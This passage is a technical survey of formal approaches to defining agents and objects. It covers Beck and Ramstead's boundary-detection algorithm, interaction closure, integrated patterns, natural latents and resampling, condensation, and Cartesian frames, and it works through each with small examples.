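Beck and Ramstead simulated a flame travelling along a fuse to test an algorithm that finds moving boundaries in recorded data. Like the wave that Wentworth suggested as a test, the flame moves and keeps replacing the matter it consists of. The algorithm infers an object's location and behaviour together, so nobody has to identify the object first.

The fuse also shows why finding a blanket isn't enough. Each piece of fuse directly affects only its neighbours, so every segment has a blanket, whether or not it is burning. Beck and Ramstead therefore prefer the division of the system that gives the simplest description of how the whole system changes. They can't check every division, because the problem is NP-hard even with fixed boundaries, meaning no known algorithm solves every large case quickly.

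### A label for every element at every moment

The data are measurements of many small elements over time. In the fuse, an element is a fixed position, and the measurements are the temperature, fuel and oxidizer there. At each moment every element has a hidden label, which is object, boundary or environment. As the flame passes, a position's label changes from environment to boundary to object, and then back. The labels are random variables, so the boundary can be in different places in different histories, which isn't possible if the boundary is a fixed set of nodes.

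A label can't change directly between environment and object, so the measurements must be frequent enough that an object never jumps past its own boundary. In the three-cell world, the agent's step to the left would break this rule by turning cell L directly from environment into object.

Three short lists of numbers describe the elements with each label: $s$ for the environment, $b$ for the boundary and $z$ for the object. With primes for the next step, the version that Beck and Ramstead tested on single objects is

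$$\begin{pmatrix} s' \\ b' \\ z' \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} A_{ss} & A_{sb} & 0 \\ A_{bs} & A_{bb} & A_{bz} \\ 0 & A_{zb} & A_{zz} \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} s \\ b \\ z \end{pmatrix} + \text{constant} + \text{noise}.$$

The zeros prevent the environment and the object from affecting each other directly. An element's label selects one of the three lists, and the element's measurements are a linear function of that list, plus noise. Each label can have several "roles", each with its own linear function. The flame's environment needs more than one role because burned and unburned fuse look very different.

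To fit the model, the algorithm holds the paths of $s$, $b$ and $z$ fixed and estimates how probable each label is for each element at each moment. Then it holds those probabilities fixed and re-estimates the paths. It alternates between these two steps until the estimates settle, then updates the matrices and other parameters and starts again. The aim is to maximise a lower bound on the log probability of the data. This bound penalises needless complexity. Different starting points can lead to different answers, so Beck and Ramstead ran the algorithm at least ten times on each system, with 50 rounds of training per run, and kept the run with the highest bound.

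The zeros in the matrix don't guarantee a Markov blanket, because this boundary can respond to both sides at once. That makes it a collider, like Sandved-Smith and Da Costa's undivided blanket. Beck and Ramstead's claim that the two sides' paths are independent given the boundary's path therefore needs a further condition, such as Friston's one-way rules.

### Four simulated systems

| System | Data and settings | Labels in the main result |
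|---|---|---|
| Newton's cradle | Five hanging balls, with up to three pulled aside by the same random angle | Moving balls are the object and resting balls the environment |
| Burning fuse | 200 flames, measured at 200 positions and 800 times, with four numbers in each list and 12 roles in total | The flame is the object, and its front and back edges are the boundary |
| Lorenz attractor | The position of one point that moves chaotically between two lobes | One lobe is the object, the other the environment, and the crossing between them the boundary |
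| Artificial cell | Particles that attract and repel one another, with up to 11 objects allowed | Five objects, which are different stages of a membrane and a nucleus |

The evidence is mostly pictures of the labels beside the simulated system. Beck and Ramstead report a few measurements for the fuse, where the fitted dynamics had about six of a possible 12 dimensions and typically used about seven roles. They don't score any of the labellings against a known correct answer.

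The fuse is the most convincing case. The object label followed the flame, and when one flame went out, the label disappeared. Some runs labeled the burned part of the fuse as the object instead, but their bounds were lower. Surprisingly, the object's variables tracked the heat released and contained little information about the flame's position, which the environment's variables tracked much better.

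In Newton's cradle, an older method based on the forces between balls always chose the middle ball as the boundary, whichever balls were moving. The new algorithm usually followed the moving balls from one side to the other, but it labelled balls as boundary only during brief collisions, so most of the time no ball was part of the boundary. In another common solution, the resting balls were the boundary, and a moving ball was labelled as the object on one side and the environment on the other. Beck and Ramstead argue that people see the cradle in both ways, but the system's boundary still depends on which solution we accept.

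The Lorenz attractor has only one element, so its labels separate periods of time rather than parts of the system. Similarly, in the artificial cell, the membrane was labelled as a new object when it grew rotating arms, and so was the nucleus when it tightened. Eight particles between the membrane and the nucleus kept switching labels. Relabelling is a reasonable way to mark changes in behaviour, but it doesn't show that the later membrane is the same thing as the earlier one.

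### When two objects are of the same type

Beck and Ramstead define an object's type by the statistics of its boundary. Two objects are strongly equivalent if their boundaries have the same probability of following each whole path. They are weakly equivalent if their boundaries spend the same share of time in each state, even if the order differs. A thermostat that turns its heater on at every second step is weakly but not strongly equivalent to one that tosses a coin, if only the heater is considered.

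An object affects its surroundings only through its boundary, so if we replaced the inside and the boundary behaved as before, nothing outside would change. Suppose one thermostat stores "warm" as 1 and another stores it as 0, with the heater wired to match. Their memories differ, but their sensors and heaters behave identically, so they are the same type of object.

If we can split the boundary into actions $a$ and observations $o$, its path statistics also determine

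$$p(a_t \mid o_{<t}),$$

the probability of each action given the earlier observations, which is the object's policy. The statistics likewise determine how observations respond to earlier actions, which depends on the environment. Beck and Ramstead acknowledge that this makes types specific to an environment. The same thermostat therefore changes type when we move it. In the frozen room, two successive sensor readings agree 82 percent of the time, and in the fresh room they agree half the time. For a definition of an agent's type, it would be more natural to compare policies alone.

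Beck and Ramstead also work in the other direction, from a specified boundary to the dynamics that would produce it. They start with a reference distribution $p$ over paths, which represents ordinary physics, and require some quantity $f$ at the boundary to have a given average at each time. The distribution that meets this requirement with the smallest KL divergence from $p$ is

$$q(\text{path}) \propto p(\text{path})\, \exp\!\left(-\int \lambda(t) f(t)\, dt\right),$$

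where $\lambda$ is set so that the average comes out right. For a flame, $f$ is the temperature at the burning point, and its average must equal the ignition temperature. The most probable temperatures then follow the usual equation for heat flow, with a source of heat at that point. This flame is a derivation on paper, separate from the simulated fuse. It describes what keeps a flame going once somebody has defined its boundary, and Beck and Ramstead accept that it can't tell us which boundaries to define.

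### What the algorithm needs in advance

Someone has to choose the elements, what to measure about them, the maximum number of objects, the length of each list and the number of roles. The preference for simplicity can leave some objects, list entries or roles unused, as when the artificial cell needed only five of its 11 objects. It can't add an object beyond the maximum or correct a poor choice of elements.

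The assumed form of the dynamics matters too. Beck and Ramstead warn that the fitted model can't be relied on for prediction. Its dynamics are linear, so it treats nonlinear regularities as noise. In the general form of their model, the boundary's variables influence how labels change, but the tested version drops this link to simplify the calculation. Without new data, its labels soon drift toward being equally likely everywhere, and the model loses track of the object.

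The algorithm finds objects but doesn't test whether they are agents. A flame counts as an object as readily as a cell does, and any object whose boundary has inputs and outputs has a policy in the sense above. Beck and Ramstead claim that good labels help people predict and summarise data, but not that the labels reveal what exists at a deeper level.

Their interest in objects comes partly from artificial intelligence. Both work at the company Noumenal Labs. In *How To Build A Brain*, Ramstead, Pattisapu and colleagues (2025) at the company argue that machine intelligence should be built from models of physical objects instead of language. They distinguish a model, which passively processes data, from an agent, which interacts with whatever produces the data. The detection algorithm does not make this distinction among the objects it finds.

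### Descriptions that lose no predictive power

A description in terms of a few large-scale variables is most useful if the fine detail adds nothing to its predictions. Biehl, Salge and Polani, in *Towards designing artificial universes for artificial agents under interaction closure*, turn this into a condition. Let $X$ be the complete state of a small world, and let $S$ and $M$ be two large-scale variables that depend on it, such as a sensor and a memory. There is strong interaction closure from $S$ to $M$ if

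$$I(M'; X' \mid S) = 0.$$

Someone who knows the sensor's current state then learns nothing more about the memory's next state from the complete next state of the world. The weaker form replaces $X'$ with the current state $X$. To measure how strongly the sensor appears to control the memory, they use

$$I(M'; S \mid M),$$

the information that the sensor adds for someone who already knows the memory's current state. They call this apparent control, because the underlying state $X$ does all the causal work.

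Their example is a world with six states. The memory is 1 in states 1 to 3 and 2 in states 4 to 6. The sensor is 1 in states 1 and 4 and 2 in the others. From states 1 and 4, the world moves at random to one of the first three states, and from the others it moves at random to one of the last three. The sensor's current value is therefore always the memory's next value. Interaction closure holds exactly, and the apparent control is 0.957 bits, the maximum possible given how unpredictable the memory otherwise is. But the world consists only of six states and the probabilities of moving between them, with no separate sensor or memory.

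Closure alone doesn't ensure control. If the sensor and memory always carried the same information, the sensor would add nothing and the apparent control would be zero. Biehl and colleagues use these conditions to design worlds, and leave larger networks that could represent a whole agent to later work. The conditions could also test Beck and Ramstead's fitted variables, which may look simple only because the model treats the missing detail as noise.

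### Patterns that are shorter to record whole

Identifying Biehl, Ikegami and Polani's patterns of particular values requires the probabilities of the whole network, but no hidden variables or assumed form for the dynamics. Under the measure in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, a pattern is an entity if each of its parts makes the others more probable. *Specific and Complete Local Integration of Patterns in Bayesian Networks* (Biehl, Ikegami and Polani, 2017) shows that this measure can also be read as a saving in code length.

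In the best possible code, recording an event with probability $p$ takes about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. The three-cell pattern "1 in M, then 1 in L" has probability 1/4, so it takes two bits. If we record its parts separately, the first takes one bit and the second takes two. Recording the pattern whole saves one bit, which is its score. A pattern is an entity if recording it whole takes fewer bits than recording it in pieces, however we divide it.

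We can also start from a complete history and ask how it falls apart. Take the history in which the agent carries a 1 from M to L and leaves R empty, and ignore the coin. Recording the whole history takes two bits, and dividing it can take more:

| How we divide the history | Extra bits |
|---|---|
| M, L and R together | 0 |
| M with L, and R alone | 1 |
| L with R, and M alone | 1 |
| M with R, and L alone | 2 |
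| All three separate | 2 |

Next, we discard any division that we could split further without adding bits. This removes the division that joins M with R, because separating them adds no bits. Biehl and colleagues' disintegration theorem guarantees that every group of two or more variables in the remaining divisions is an entity. Here those groups are the whole history, M with L, and L with R.

M with L is the agent at two successive moments. L with R reflects only that the agent can't be in two places at once, yet it does equally well. Biehl and colleagues also found overlapping entities in their own small examples. The theorem therefore gives entities a special place in the structure of a history, but choosing the agent among them requires a further criterion.

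The amount of calculation also grows very quickly with the number of variables. Ten variables can be divided in 115,975 ways, and a full test has to check all of them except the undivided whole. Biehl and colleagues therefore used only the division into single cells in their earlier tests on the Game of Life. A positive score on that division is necessary but not sufficient for something to be an entity.

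They used a four-by-four grid whose edges wrap around, with every starting state equally likely, and looked at steps 8 to 10. A blank grid scored 4.9 over those three steps, and the highest-scoring history scored 85.4. They then took a history with a moving pattern and tried every way of choosing 14 cells at each step. The best choice scored 54.4 and used different cells at different steps. When they shifted the starting state down by one cell, the original choice scored 39.8, while the same choice shifted down by one cell again scored 54.4.

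The second 54.4 had to match the first, because shifting everything on a wrap-around grid changes none of the probabilities. The fall to 39.8 is more informative because it shows that the measure is lower for a region that does not move with the pattern. But 14 of 16 cells is nearly the whole grid, so the result is weak evidence that the measure can find an object within its surroundings. Biehl and colleagues call the results inconclusive for structures relevant to agents.

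The measure could have an advantage when an object changes. If two gliders collide and one emerges, it may be a new glider, or one of the originals may have absorbed the other. A score for the pattern across the whole collision could in principle distinguish these cases, though Biehl and colleagues have not shown that it does. Because the score depends only on a pattern's own parts, a pattern that is an entity in one history is an entity in every history where it occurs. But Beck and Ramstead's types depend on how an object interacts with its environment.

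### When a pattern acts

Biehl and Polani count an entity as acting if another entity in the same place and surroundings could have turned out differently at the next step. They also apply this definition, and their matching one of perception, to an agent that always occupies the same variables. Let $M_t$ be the agent's state and $E_t$ the environment's. Some entity then acts at time $t$ exactly when

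$$H(M_{t+1} \mid E_t) > 0,$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty that remains about the agent's next state once we know the environment's current one. An observer who is part of the environment can't predict such an action with certainty. Perceptions become groups of environment states that affect the agent's next state in the same way. A thermostat made up of a memory and a heater has two perceptions, a warm reading and a cold one, because nothing else outside affects what it does next.

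This thermostat acts in the frozen room. The current reading determines the memory's next state, but the heater's next state is a copy of the previous reading. The room and the current reading leave 0.47 bits of uncertainty about that previous reading, and so about the heater's next state, even though the environment determined that state one step earlier.

Biehl and Polani mention a stricter version in which the surroundings must match over several steps. If they must match over two steps, the thermostat no longer counts as acting. Whether something is an agent can therefore depend on how much of its environment's past we include. The definition also doesn't require an action to achieve anything, since the heater in the frozen room has no effect on the temperature.

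## Shared latent variables in place of cuts

Beck and Ramstead's algorithm and Biehl's patterns both require a decision about which variables belong to an object at each moment. Wentworth's later work avoids that decision. He noticed that the Telephone Theorem, his result about information that passes through many layers, requires the surviving information to be in every layer. If information reaches a distant place, we can therefore recover it from many separate places along the way, and we can define it by that redundancy without choosing layers.

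His example is a gear turning in a gearbox. We can estimate the gear's speed reasonably well from any patch of metal with only a hundred or so atoms. If we lose one patch, we can still estimate the speed from the others, but we lose most of the information about how the atoms in that patch were vibrating.

### Throwing a value away and redrawing it

Wentworth makes this precise with resampling. We start with a value for every variable. Then we repeatedly pick a variable at random and replace its value with one drawn from its probability distribution given the values of all the others. The redundant information is whatever information about the initial values remains in the final values after many repetitions.

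Suppose a coin toss has an accurate written record. If we discard either one, we can redraw it from the other, so the bit survives however many times we repeat this. If the record is instead wrong one time in ten, the redraws form the same kind of chain as the noisy bit whispered down a line, and the bit is soon lost.

Most cases lie in between. Suppose we measure a stick $n$ times, each time with an independent error of standard deviation $\sigma$. We redraw the length given the measurements, then the measurements given the length, and so on. Each step shifts the value by about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. With 10,000 measurements, a hundred rounds move it by only about $0.14\sigma$, but a million rounds would erase the original value. In any finite model where every combination of values is possible, resampling eventually erases all information about the starting values. Wentworth therefore works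 with infinitely large models. In these, what survives depends on whether the number of variables or the number of redraws grows faster, a problem he leaves to mathematicians.

His argument that resampling gives the same summary as the Telephone Theorem starts from a graph in which variables interact directly only with their neighbours. To redraw a variable we need only its neighbours' values, so resampling creates no long-range links. Once we know its final state, $X^\infty$, the original variables still interact only with their neighbours. We can then apply the Telephone Theorem again with $X^\infty$ known. Let $M_1, M_2, \ldots$ be nested blankets that don't overlap. Any information that survives must be a quantity that neighbouring blankets both determine. But resampling conserves every such quantity, because one blanket stores its value while we redraw a variable in the other. $X^\infty$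 therefore already contains it, and

$$I(M_1; M_n \mid X^\infty) \to 0.$$

In the original theorem, each layer had its own summary, and a different series of blankets could require different summaries. Here one summary works for every series. The proof is only a sketch. It treats the surviving quantities as exactly conserved, but the average length of the doubling strings isn't exactly conserved at any finite layer. It also uses the Hammersley–Clifford theorem, which in its usual form assumes that every combination of values is possible, but an exact constraint rules some out.

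### The two requirements

A latent variable is one that we don't observe but introduce to explain how the observed variables depend on one another. A natural latent $\Lambda$ over observed parts $X_1, \ldots, X_n$ meets two requirements:

- **Mediation:** the parts are independent given $\Lambda$.
- **Redundancy:** we can still work out $\Lambda$ if any one part is missing.

If two strings of 20 random bits agree in their first ten places and are otherwise independent, the ten shared bits are a natural latent. The first five of them are redundant but don't mediate, because the strings still share the other five. One entire string mediates, but we can't recover all of it from the other.

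*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) has the stronger requirement that each part alone determine $\Lambda$. The two requirements are equivalent when there are two parts, since leaving one out leaves the other, but not when there are more. For example, if two bits are random and a third records whether they match, any two of the three determine the whole triple, but no single bit does. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* also replaces the condition in earlier posts with the stronger one.

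Exact natural latents are rare. Two parts have one only if they are independent given some quantity that each part alone determines, and in most pairs no such quantity accounts for all of the dependence.

### Why a mediator determines whatever is redundant

Suppose that $\Lambda$ mediates between the parts and that some other variable, $\Lambda'$, is redundant. Then $\Lambda$ determines $\Lambda'$.

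If the variables have finitely many values, then any values of the parts that are possible separately given $\Lambda$ are also possible together, because the parts are independent given $\Lambda$. We can therefore turn any possible combination into any other by changing one part at a time, passing only through possible combinations. We can compute $\Lambda'$ without the part being changed, so $\Lambda'$ stays the same at each step. $\Lambda$ therefore determines $\Lambda'$.

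Wentworth and Lorell prove their version with rules for manipulating graphs, and it tolerates errors. For two parts we can get the approximate result from the chain rule for information:

$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \;\le\; I(\Lambda'; X_1 \mid \Lambda) + H(\Lambda' \mid X_1) \;\le\; I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda) + H(\Lambda' \mid X_2) + H(\Lambda' \mid X_1).$$

The first step splits the uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ into the part that knowing $X_1$ would remove and the part that would remain. The second step holds because $\Lambda'$ can share information with $X_1$ only through $X_2$, except for the part of $\Lambda'$ that $X_2$ does not determine. The right-hand side is the sum of the mediation error and the two redundancy errors, so the uncertainty is small when these errors are small.

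A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant. Every other mediator therefore determines it, which makes it the smallest mediator, and it determines every other redundant variable. Any two natural latents over the same parts determine each other.

### Two observers with different models

Wentworth and Lorell apply this to two observers, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$ but explain them with different latent variables. Each observer's latent mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$. If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent Bob has chosen.

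No other kind of latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could use $X_1$ as his latent, because $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given $X_1$. Alice's latent must then be a function of $X_1$. Bob could also use $X_2$, so Alice's latent must be a function of $X_2$ too. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

In the frozen room, let the parts be two separate batches of ten sensor readings. They are independent given the room's state, and either batch leaves only about 0.003 bits of uncertainty about the room. Even if Bob has no concept of a room and just remembers the first batch, his latent determines the room's state to within 0.006 bits.

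Wentworth and Lorell hope that such guarantees will help people translate between human and AI concepts, or identify which concepts of a scientific theory will survive in its successor. But the guarantees establish only that a translation exists, and the translation may be very hard to compute. The observers must also agree on how to divide the world into $X_1$ and $X_2$, much as Critch's measures require agreement on the four factors.

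### A coin of unknown bias

Suppose we flip a coin $n$ times and consider every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. Given the bias, the flips are independent, so mediation is exact. Redundancy improves with $n$. If we leave out one flip, we lose about $0.72/n$ bits of information about the bias, or 0.0007 bits when $n$ is 1,000.

A single flip gives very little information, so for the stronger condition Wentworth and Lorell take two batches of 1,000 flips and ask how well the second predicts which side came up more often in the first. The remaining uncertainty averages 0.058 bits, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. It would be 0.92 bits with one flip per batch, about 0.18 with 100, and about 0.018 with 10,000. For long batches the uncertainty falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, because the range of biases that leave any doubt shrinks at that rate.

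By the inequality above, the bias determines the first batch's majority to within the same 0.058 bits. (The general bound in the paper gives 0.12, and Wentworth and Lorell leave the improvement as an exercise.)

However, the majority isn't a natural latent, because two batches of 1,000 flips share about 3.9 bits of information, and about 2.9 remain once we know the majority in the first. The exact bias mediates perfectly but isn't redundant enough. The second batch adds about half a bit of information about it, however long the batches are, because doubling the number of flips halves the variance of the estimate. Rounding the bias makes it more redundant, but then it mediates less well. *Approximately Deterministic Natural Latents* calls a die's bias, "to reasonable precision", a natural latent between two batches of 1,000 rolls. That qualification is essential, but the definition doesn't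 determine what precision to use.

### Which approximate results hold

A natural latent can also be stochastic, a looser kind that the parts don't have to determine. Each part only has to give as much information about the latent as all the parts together. A commenter on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* gives the example of a bathroom where the temperature affects both whether the mirror fogs and whether you have goose pimples. Once you know whether the mirror has fogged, checking your skin gives you almost no more information about the temperature, although you still don't know it exactly. The post claimed that whenever a stochastic latent exists, a deterministic one does too. In this example, the deterministic latent would be roughly whether the temperature is in the range at which the mirror fogs.

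The proof in that post relied on another result from August 2025, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. This result resamples the latent, whereas Wentworth's original procedure resampled the observed parts. The new latent is drawn using only one of the two parts, so one redundancy condition holds exactly. The post claimed that the other condition would hold with at most nine times the original error, measured by KL divergence.

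Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found that this is false. The proof shrinks all the errors towards zero and then replaces KL divergence with a simpler formula that is accurate when two distributions are nearly equal. But the shrinking can reduce two probabilities together without changing their ratio. If one is double the other, it stays double, and the simpler formula never becomes accurate. In their first counterexample, the new error was more than ten times the old one. In a later counterexample, the ratio grows without limit, so no constant can replace the nine.

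Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, rescued the idea with a different measure,

$$JS(U, V) = \tfrac12 D\big(U \,\|\, \tfrac{U+V}{2}\big) + \tfrac12 D\big(V \,\|\, \tfrac{U+V}{2}\big).$$

The square root of this measure obeys the triangle inequality, so Lorell can bound the total distance across several steps by adding the distances for each step. The redrawn latent satisfies one redundancy condition exactly, and each of its other two errors is at most five times the sum of the original three. Lorell acknowledges that the choice of measure still needs a better justification than making the proof work.

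In August 2026 Lorell published a new proof that a stochastic natural latent implies a deterministic one under the original measure. He produced it with the help of language models, and the proof checker Lean verified it. The proof bounds the total deterministic error at 1,771 times the total stochastic error, and contributors soon reduced that factor to 96. With the smaller factor, a total stochastic error of 0.001 bits guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error below 0.1 bits. Numerical searches suggest that the true factor is close to 2. The proof is too unwieldy to explain why the result holds, and Lorell didn't attempt a prose version.

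| Claim | Measure of error | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A mediator determines whatever is redundant | KL divergence and entropy | Proved without resampling |
| Redrawing a latent conserves redundancy | KL divergence | False, with no limit on the error ratio |
| Redrawing a latent conserves redundancy and mediation | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Proved, with a factor of 5 |
| A stochastic natural latent implies a deterministic one | KL divergence | First proof invalid; proved in 2026, with a factor of 96 after improvements |

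Even a trivial latent can have a small error. Harwood points out in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* that a constant always satisfies redundancy, and its mediation error is the information that the two parts share. If they share very little, the constant is an excellent natural latent. A copy of one part always mediates, and its redundancy error is the uncertainty that the other part leaves about it. For two single readings in the frozen room, the constant has an error of 0.32 bits. For the two 20-bit strings, both trivial choices have an error of ten bits while the shared bits have none, so the natural latent does identify real structure there.

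### An object without an edge

This approach defines an object by the information its parts share. For a gas at equilibrium, we can measure the temperature in any chunk that isn't too small, and given that temperature, the remaining details of well-separated chunks are independent. We don't need to draw a boundary around the gas or arrange it in layers.

This helps with things that move. In the three-cell world, we can treat the snapshots of all the cells at steps 0 and 1 as the two parts. Each snapshot reveals the agent's private bit, and the two are independent given that bit, so the bit is an exact natural latent whichever way the agent goes. Unlike the flower criterion, this doesn't need a region that follows the object. But we can't learn the agent's location from the latent. If we use single cells as the parts instead, the left cell at step 1 is empty half the time, which leaves half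 a bit of uncertainty about the private bit.

Natural latents also work at finite distances, which the Telephone Theorem handled awkwardly. In the earlier example of two noisy bits passed along a line, the bit with an error rate of one in a million is a natural latent between the two ends over twenty steps, with total errors of about 0.0004 bits. Wentworth and Lorell expect the same in any process where some features last and everything else is scrambled.

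In the frozen room, the readings in the thermostat's sensor, memory and heater are independent given the room's state. If each reading were wrong only once in a thousand times, any one of them would leave 0.011 bits of uncertainty about that state. The natural latent over the thermostat's parts would then be the room's state, which is what the thermostat tracks, so finding the latent doesn't identify the thermostat itself.

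The definition also doesn't refer to causes. A thermostat that sets the temperature of a room and a thermometer that only reads it can share the same latent with the room, so we can't use the latent to distinguish actions from observations. The definition doesn't capture distance either. A copied page is equally redundant with its original whether it is in the next room or in another country, so we need the graph to tell how far apart they are.

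### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat, who argued that structural blankets can't follow a moving agent, published a rival account of latent variables in 2025, which he calls condensation. *Elementary Condensation* summarises its claim as roughly that there is a right answer about which concepts a set of data contains, and that any two agents who divide the data well enough will agree on them.

*Condensation*, Demski's review of the theory, contrasts condensation with Shannon's information theory, which concerns how to encode information when you have to encode everything. A compressed file may be short, but you often have to unpack the whole file to answer one question. According to *Condensation and Relevance*, condensation sorts information into separate pieces so that you can answer a typical question by looking up only a few.

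Each piece $Y_B$ has a label $B$, the set of observed variables that it helps to produce. The pieces that contribute to a variable must together determine it. For any set $A$ of observed variables, we add up the sizes of all the pieces that contribute to it:

$$\text{score}(A) = \sum_{B \cap A \neq \emptyset} H(Y_B \mid \text{pieces with labels that contain } B \text{ and more}) \;\ge\; H(X_A).$$

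A condensation is perfect if the score equals $H(X_A)$ for every $A$, so that nobody has to retrieve more than they need. For the two 20-bit strings, we file the ten shared bits under both strings and each string's ten private bits under that string alone. Retrieving either string then takes 20 bits and retrieving the pair takes 30, which is the minimum in each case. A single file with all 30 bits works equally well for the pair, but anyone who needs only one string has to retrieve ten extra bits.

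In a perfect condensation, we can recover each piece from any single variable it contributes to, which is the strong form of redundancy. Eisenstat also has a counterpart to Wentworth and Lorell's result about two observers. If both observers have perfect condensations, each piece in one is a function of the corresponding piece in the other, together with the other's pieces whose labels contain the same variables and more.

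Natural latents are a simple case of this scheme. We label the latent with all the variables, and label the details that remain in each variable with that variable alone. Conversely, the pieces that contribute to more than one variable together form a natural latent in the weaker, leave-one-out sense. Condensation and natural latents differ when variables share information in overlapping groups. Suppose three people know three secrets, and each pair shares a different one. Each person then knows two secrets, and any two people together know all three. The leave-one-out natural latent is all three secrets together, even though no single secret is known to everyone. Condensation keeps the three secrets separate and labels each with the pair that shares it.

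These labels give each piece of information an extent, which natural latents lack, so they come closer to identifying where an object is. But the labels are fixed sets of variables. In the three-cell world, the agent's private bit contributes to the middle cell at step 0 and to both the left and right cells at step 1, since the agent could go either way. To describe the left cell, we retrieve two bits, the private bit and the coin toss, although the cell's contents have only 1.5 bits of uncertainty. The extra half bit comes from retrieving the private bit even when the agent has gone right.

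## Cartesian frames, factored sets and behaviours

Natural latents and condensation do not use a boundary, but like graphical models, they start from a list of observed variables. If the list is badly chosen, everything inferred from it can be wrong. Garrabrant (2021) points out in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* that a doctor who misidentifies a symptom may reason about the wrong variables. Three other representations start from the set of everything that could happen and use it to define agents, variables or parts.

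### A table of options

A Cartesian frame is a table. Its rows are the agent's options, its columns are the ways the environment could be, and each cell contains the possible world that results. Formally, a frame over a set of worlds $W$ consists of a set $A$ of agent options, a set $E$ of environment options, and a function that assigns a world $a \cdot e$ to each pair $(a, e)$. Mathematicians call such tables Chu spaces. A row can be a whole policy instead of a single action, and the agent doesn't have to persist over time.

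The main example in Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020) is someone who may carry an umbrella:

| Agent's option | Rain | Sun | Meteor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun | meteor |
| No umbrella | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun | meteor |
| Umbrella only if it rains | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun | meteor |
| Umbrella only if it's sunny | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun | meteor |

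In the simplest version, the agent has only the top two options and there is no meteor. A property of the world is a set of worlds $S$. In a set of slides, Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, defines what the agent can do about it:

$$\mathrm{Ensure} = \{S : \text{some } a \text{ has } a \cdot e \in S \text{ for every } e\}, \qquad \mathrm{Prevent} = \{S : \text{some } a \text{ has } a \cdot e \notin S \text{ for every } e\}.$$

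The agent controls a property if it can both ensure and prevent it. Here it controls whether it has an umbrella. It can prevent "umbrella in the rain" by leaving the umbrella at home, but it can't ensure that property, because the day may be sunny.

If the agent sees the weather before choosing, it has all four options and also controls whether its umbrella matches the weather. Garrabrant treats neither carrying an umbrella nor matching the weather as more basic, though we might think of the first as the real action and the second as a complicated policy.

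The meteor strikes before the agent is born, so it adds a column with the same world in every row. The agent now controls nothing, because it can't prevent any property that includes the meteor or ensure any property that excludes it. It can still ensure that either it has an umbrella or the meteor strikes.

### Observing and controlling

For Garrabrant, an agent can observe a property if it can make its choices depend on that property. A property $S$ is observable if, for any two options $a_0$ and $a_1$, the agent also has an option that gives the same world as $a_0$ whenever the result is in $S$, and the same world as $a_1$ whenever it isn't. The agent can observe rain if it has all four options, but not if it has only the top two.

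No agent can observe what it controls, as long as there is at least one possible environment. Suppose an agent could both observe and control whether it has an umbrella. Then it would have an option that gives the same world as "no umbrella" if it has an umbrella, and the same world as "umbrella" if it doesn't. Whatever the weather, the agent would then have an umbrella exactly when it didn't have one, which is a contradiction.

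So the same four worlds without the meteor allow very different agents. If we put them all in one row, the agent observes everything and controls nothing. If we put them all in one column, the agent controls both the umbrella and the weather and observes nothing. We can also swap rows and columns, which makes the weather the agent and the person with the umbrella its environment.

Observation in this sense is all or nothing. A thermostat whose sensor is wrong one time in ten can't guarantee that its heater is on exactly when the room is cold, because the sensor misreads in some environments. The room's state is therefore not observable, even though a reading carries 0.53 bits about it in the frozen room.

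### Moving the line between agent and environment

Frames are better suited to comparing boundaries than to choosing one. Let $f(x,y,z)$ be the world that results when two teammates choose $x$ and $y$ and everything else is in state $z$. The frame for the team has the pairs $(x,y)$ as rows and $z$ as columns. The frame for the first teammate alone has $x$ as rows and the pairs $(y,z)$ as columns. Both frames use the same $f$, but the second teammate has moved from the agent to the environment.

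*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) calls the single teammate a multiplicative subagent of the team. An additive subagent has the same environment but fewer options. In the paper's example, a driver rates a seaside road 1 in rain, 5 under cloud and 7 in sun. The highway always rates 5 and a country road always rates 6. The driver can ensure a rating of 6 when all three roads are available, but only 5 after promising not to take the country road.

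They also define subagents in general and prove that every subagent combines these two kinds. We can always get from the larger agent to the smaller by removing some options and then moving part of what remains into the environment. This is useful for nested systems such as a company, its sales department and the people in it.

What an agent controls also depends on how finely we describe the world. Suppose we record only whether the person in the umbrella example gets wet, which happens only if it rains and they have no umbrella. They can make sure they stay dry, but even with all four options they can't make sure they get wet, because it may be sunny. Under this coarser description, they therefore no longer control anything.

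Cartesian frames don't identify agents, because someone has to supply the rows and columns, and any table qualifies as a frame. The theory also assumes free choice, so it can't show which physical systems make choices. Garrabrant and colleagues leave probabilities to later work, and without them a frame can't be used to measure how much a boundary leaks.

A frame doesn't represent distance either, since nothing lies between the rows and the columns. It does give some information about time order, because what the agent observes must be settled before what it controls. In chess, a player can't base her first move on her opponent's reply. But if we count that first move as part of the environment, her remaining choices can depend on the reply.

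### Dividing things and factoring states

Garrabrant (2022), in *Boundaries vs Frames*, compares this approach with drawing a boundary around an object. Suppose that the world consists of a set $O$ of things, such as atoms. We can identify an agent by listing its atoms, which divides $O$ into $A$ and everything else, $E$. Alternatively, we can start from the set of all states the world can be in and write it as a product:

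$$O = A \sqcup E \qquad \text{or} \qquad S_O = S_A \times S_E.$$

The symbol $\sqcup$ joins two sets with no elements in common. In this post, Garrabrant calls the division of things a boundary and the factorisation of states a frame.

Every division of things into groups gives a factorisation, because specifying the state of each group specifies the state of the world. But some factorisations don't come from any division. For example, the four states of two coins factor into "how the first coin landed" and "whether the coins match", but no group of coins corresponds to whether they match. Three coins can be sorted into groups in only five ways, counting the one that keeps them all together, while their eight states can be factored in 1,681 ways.

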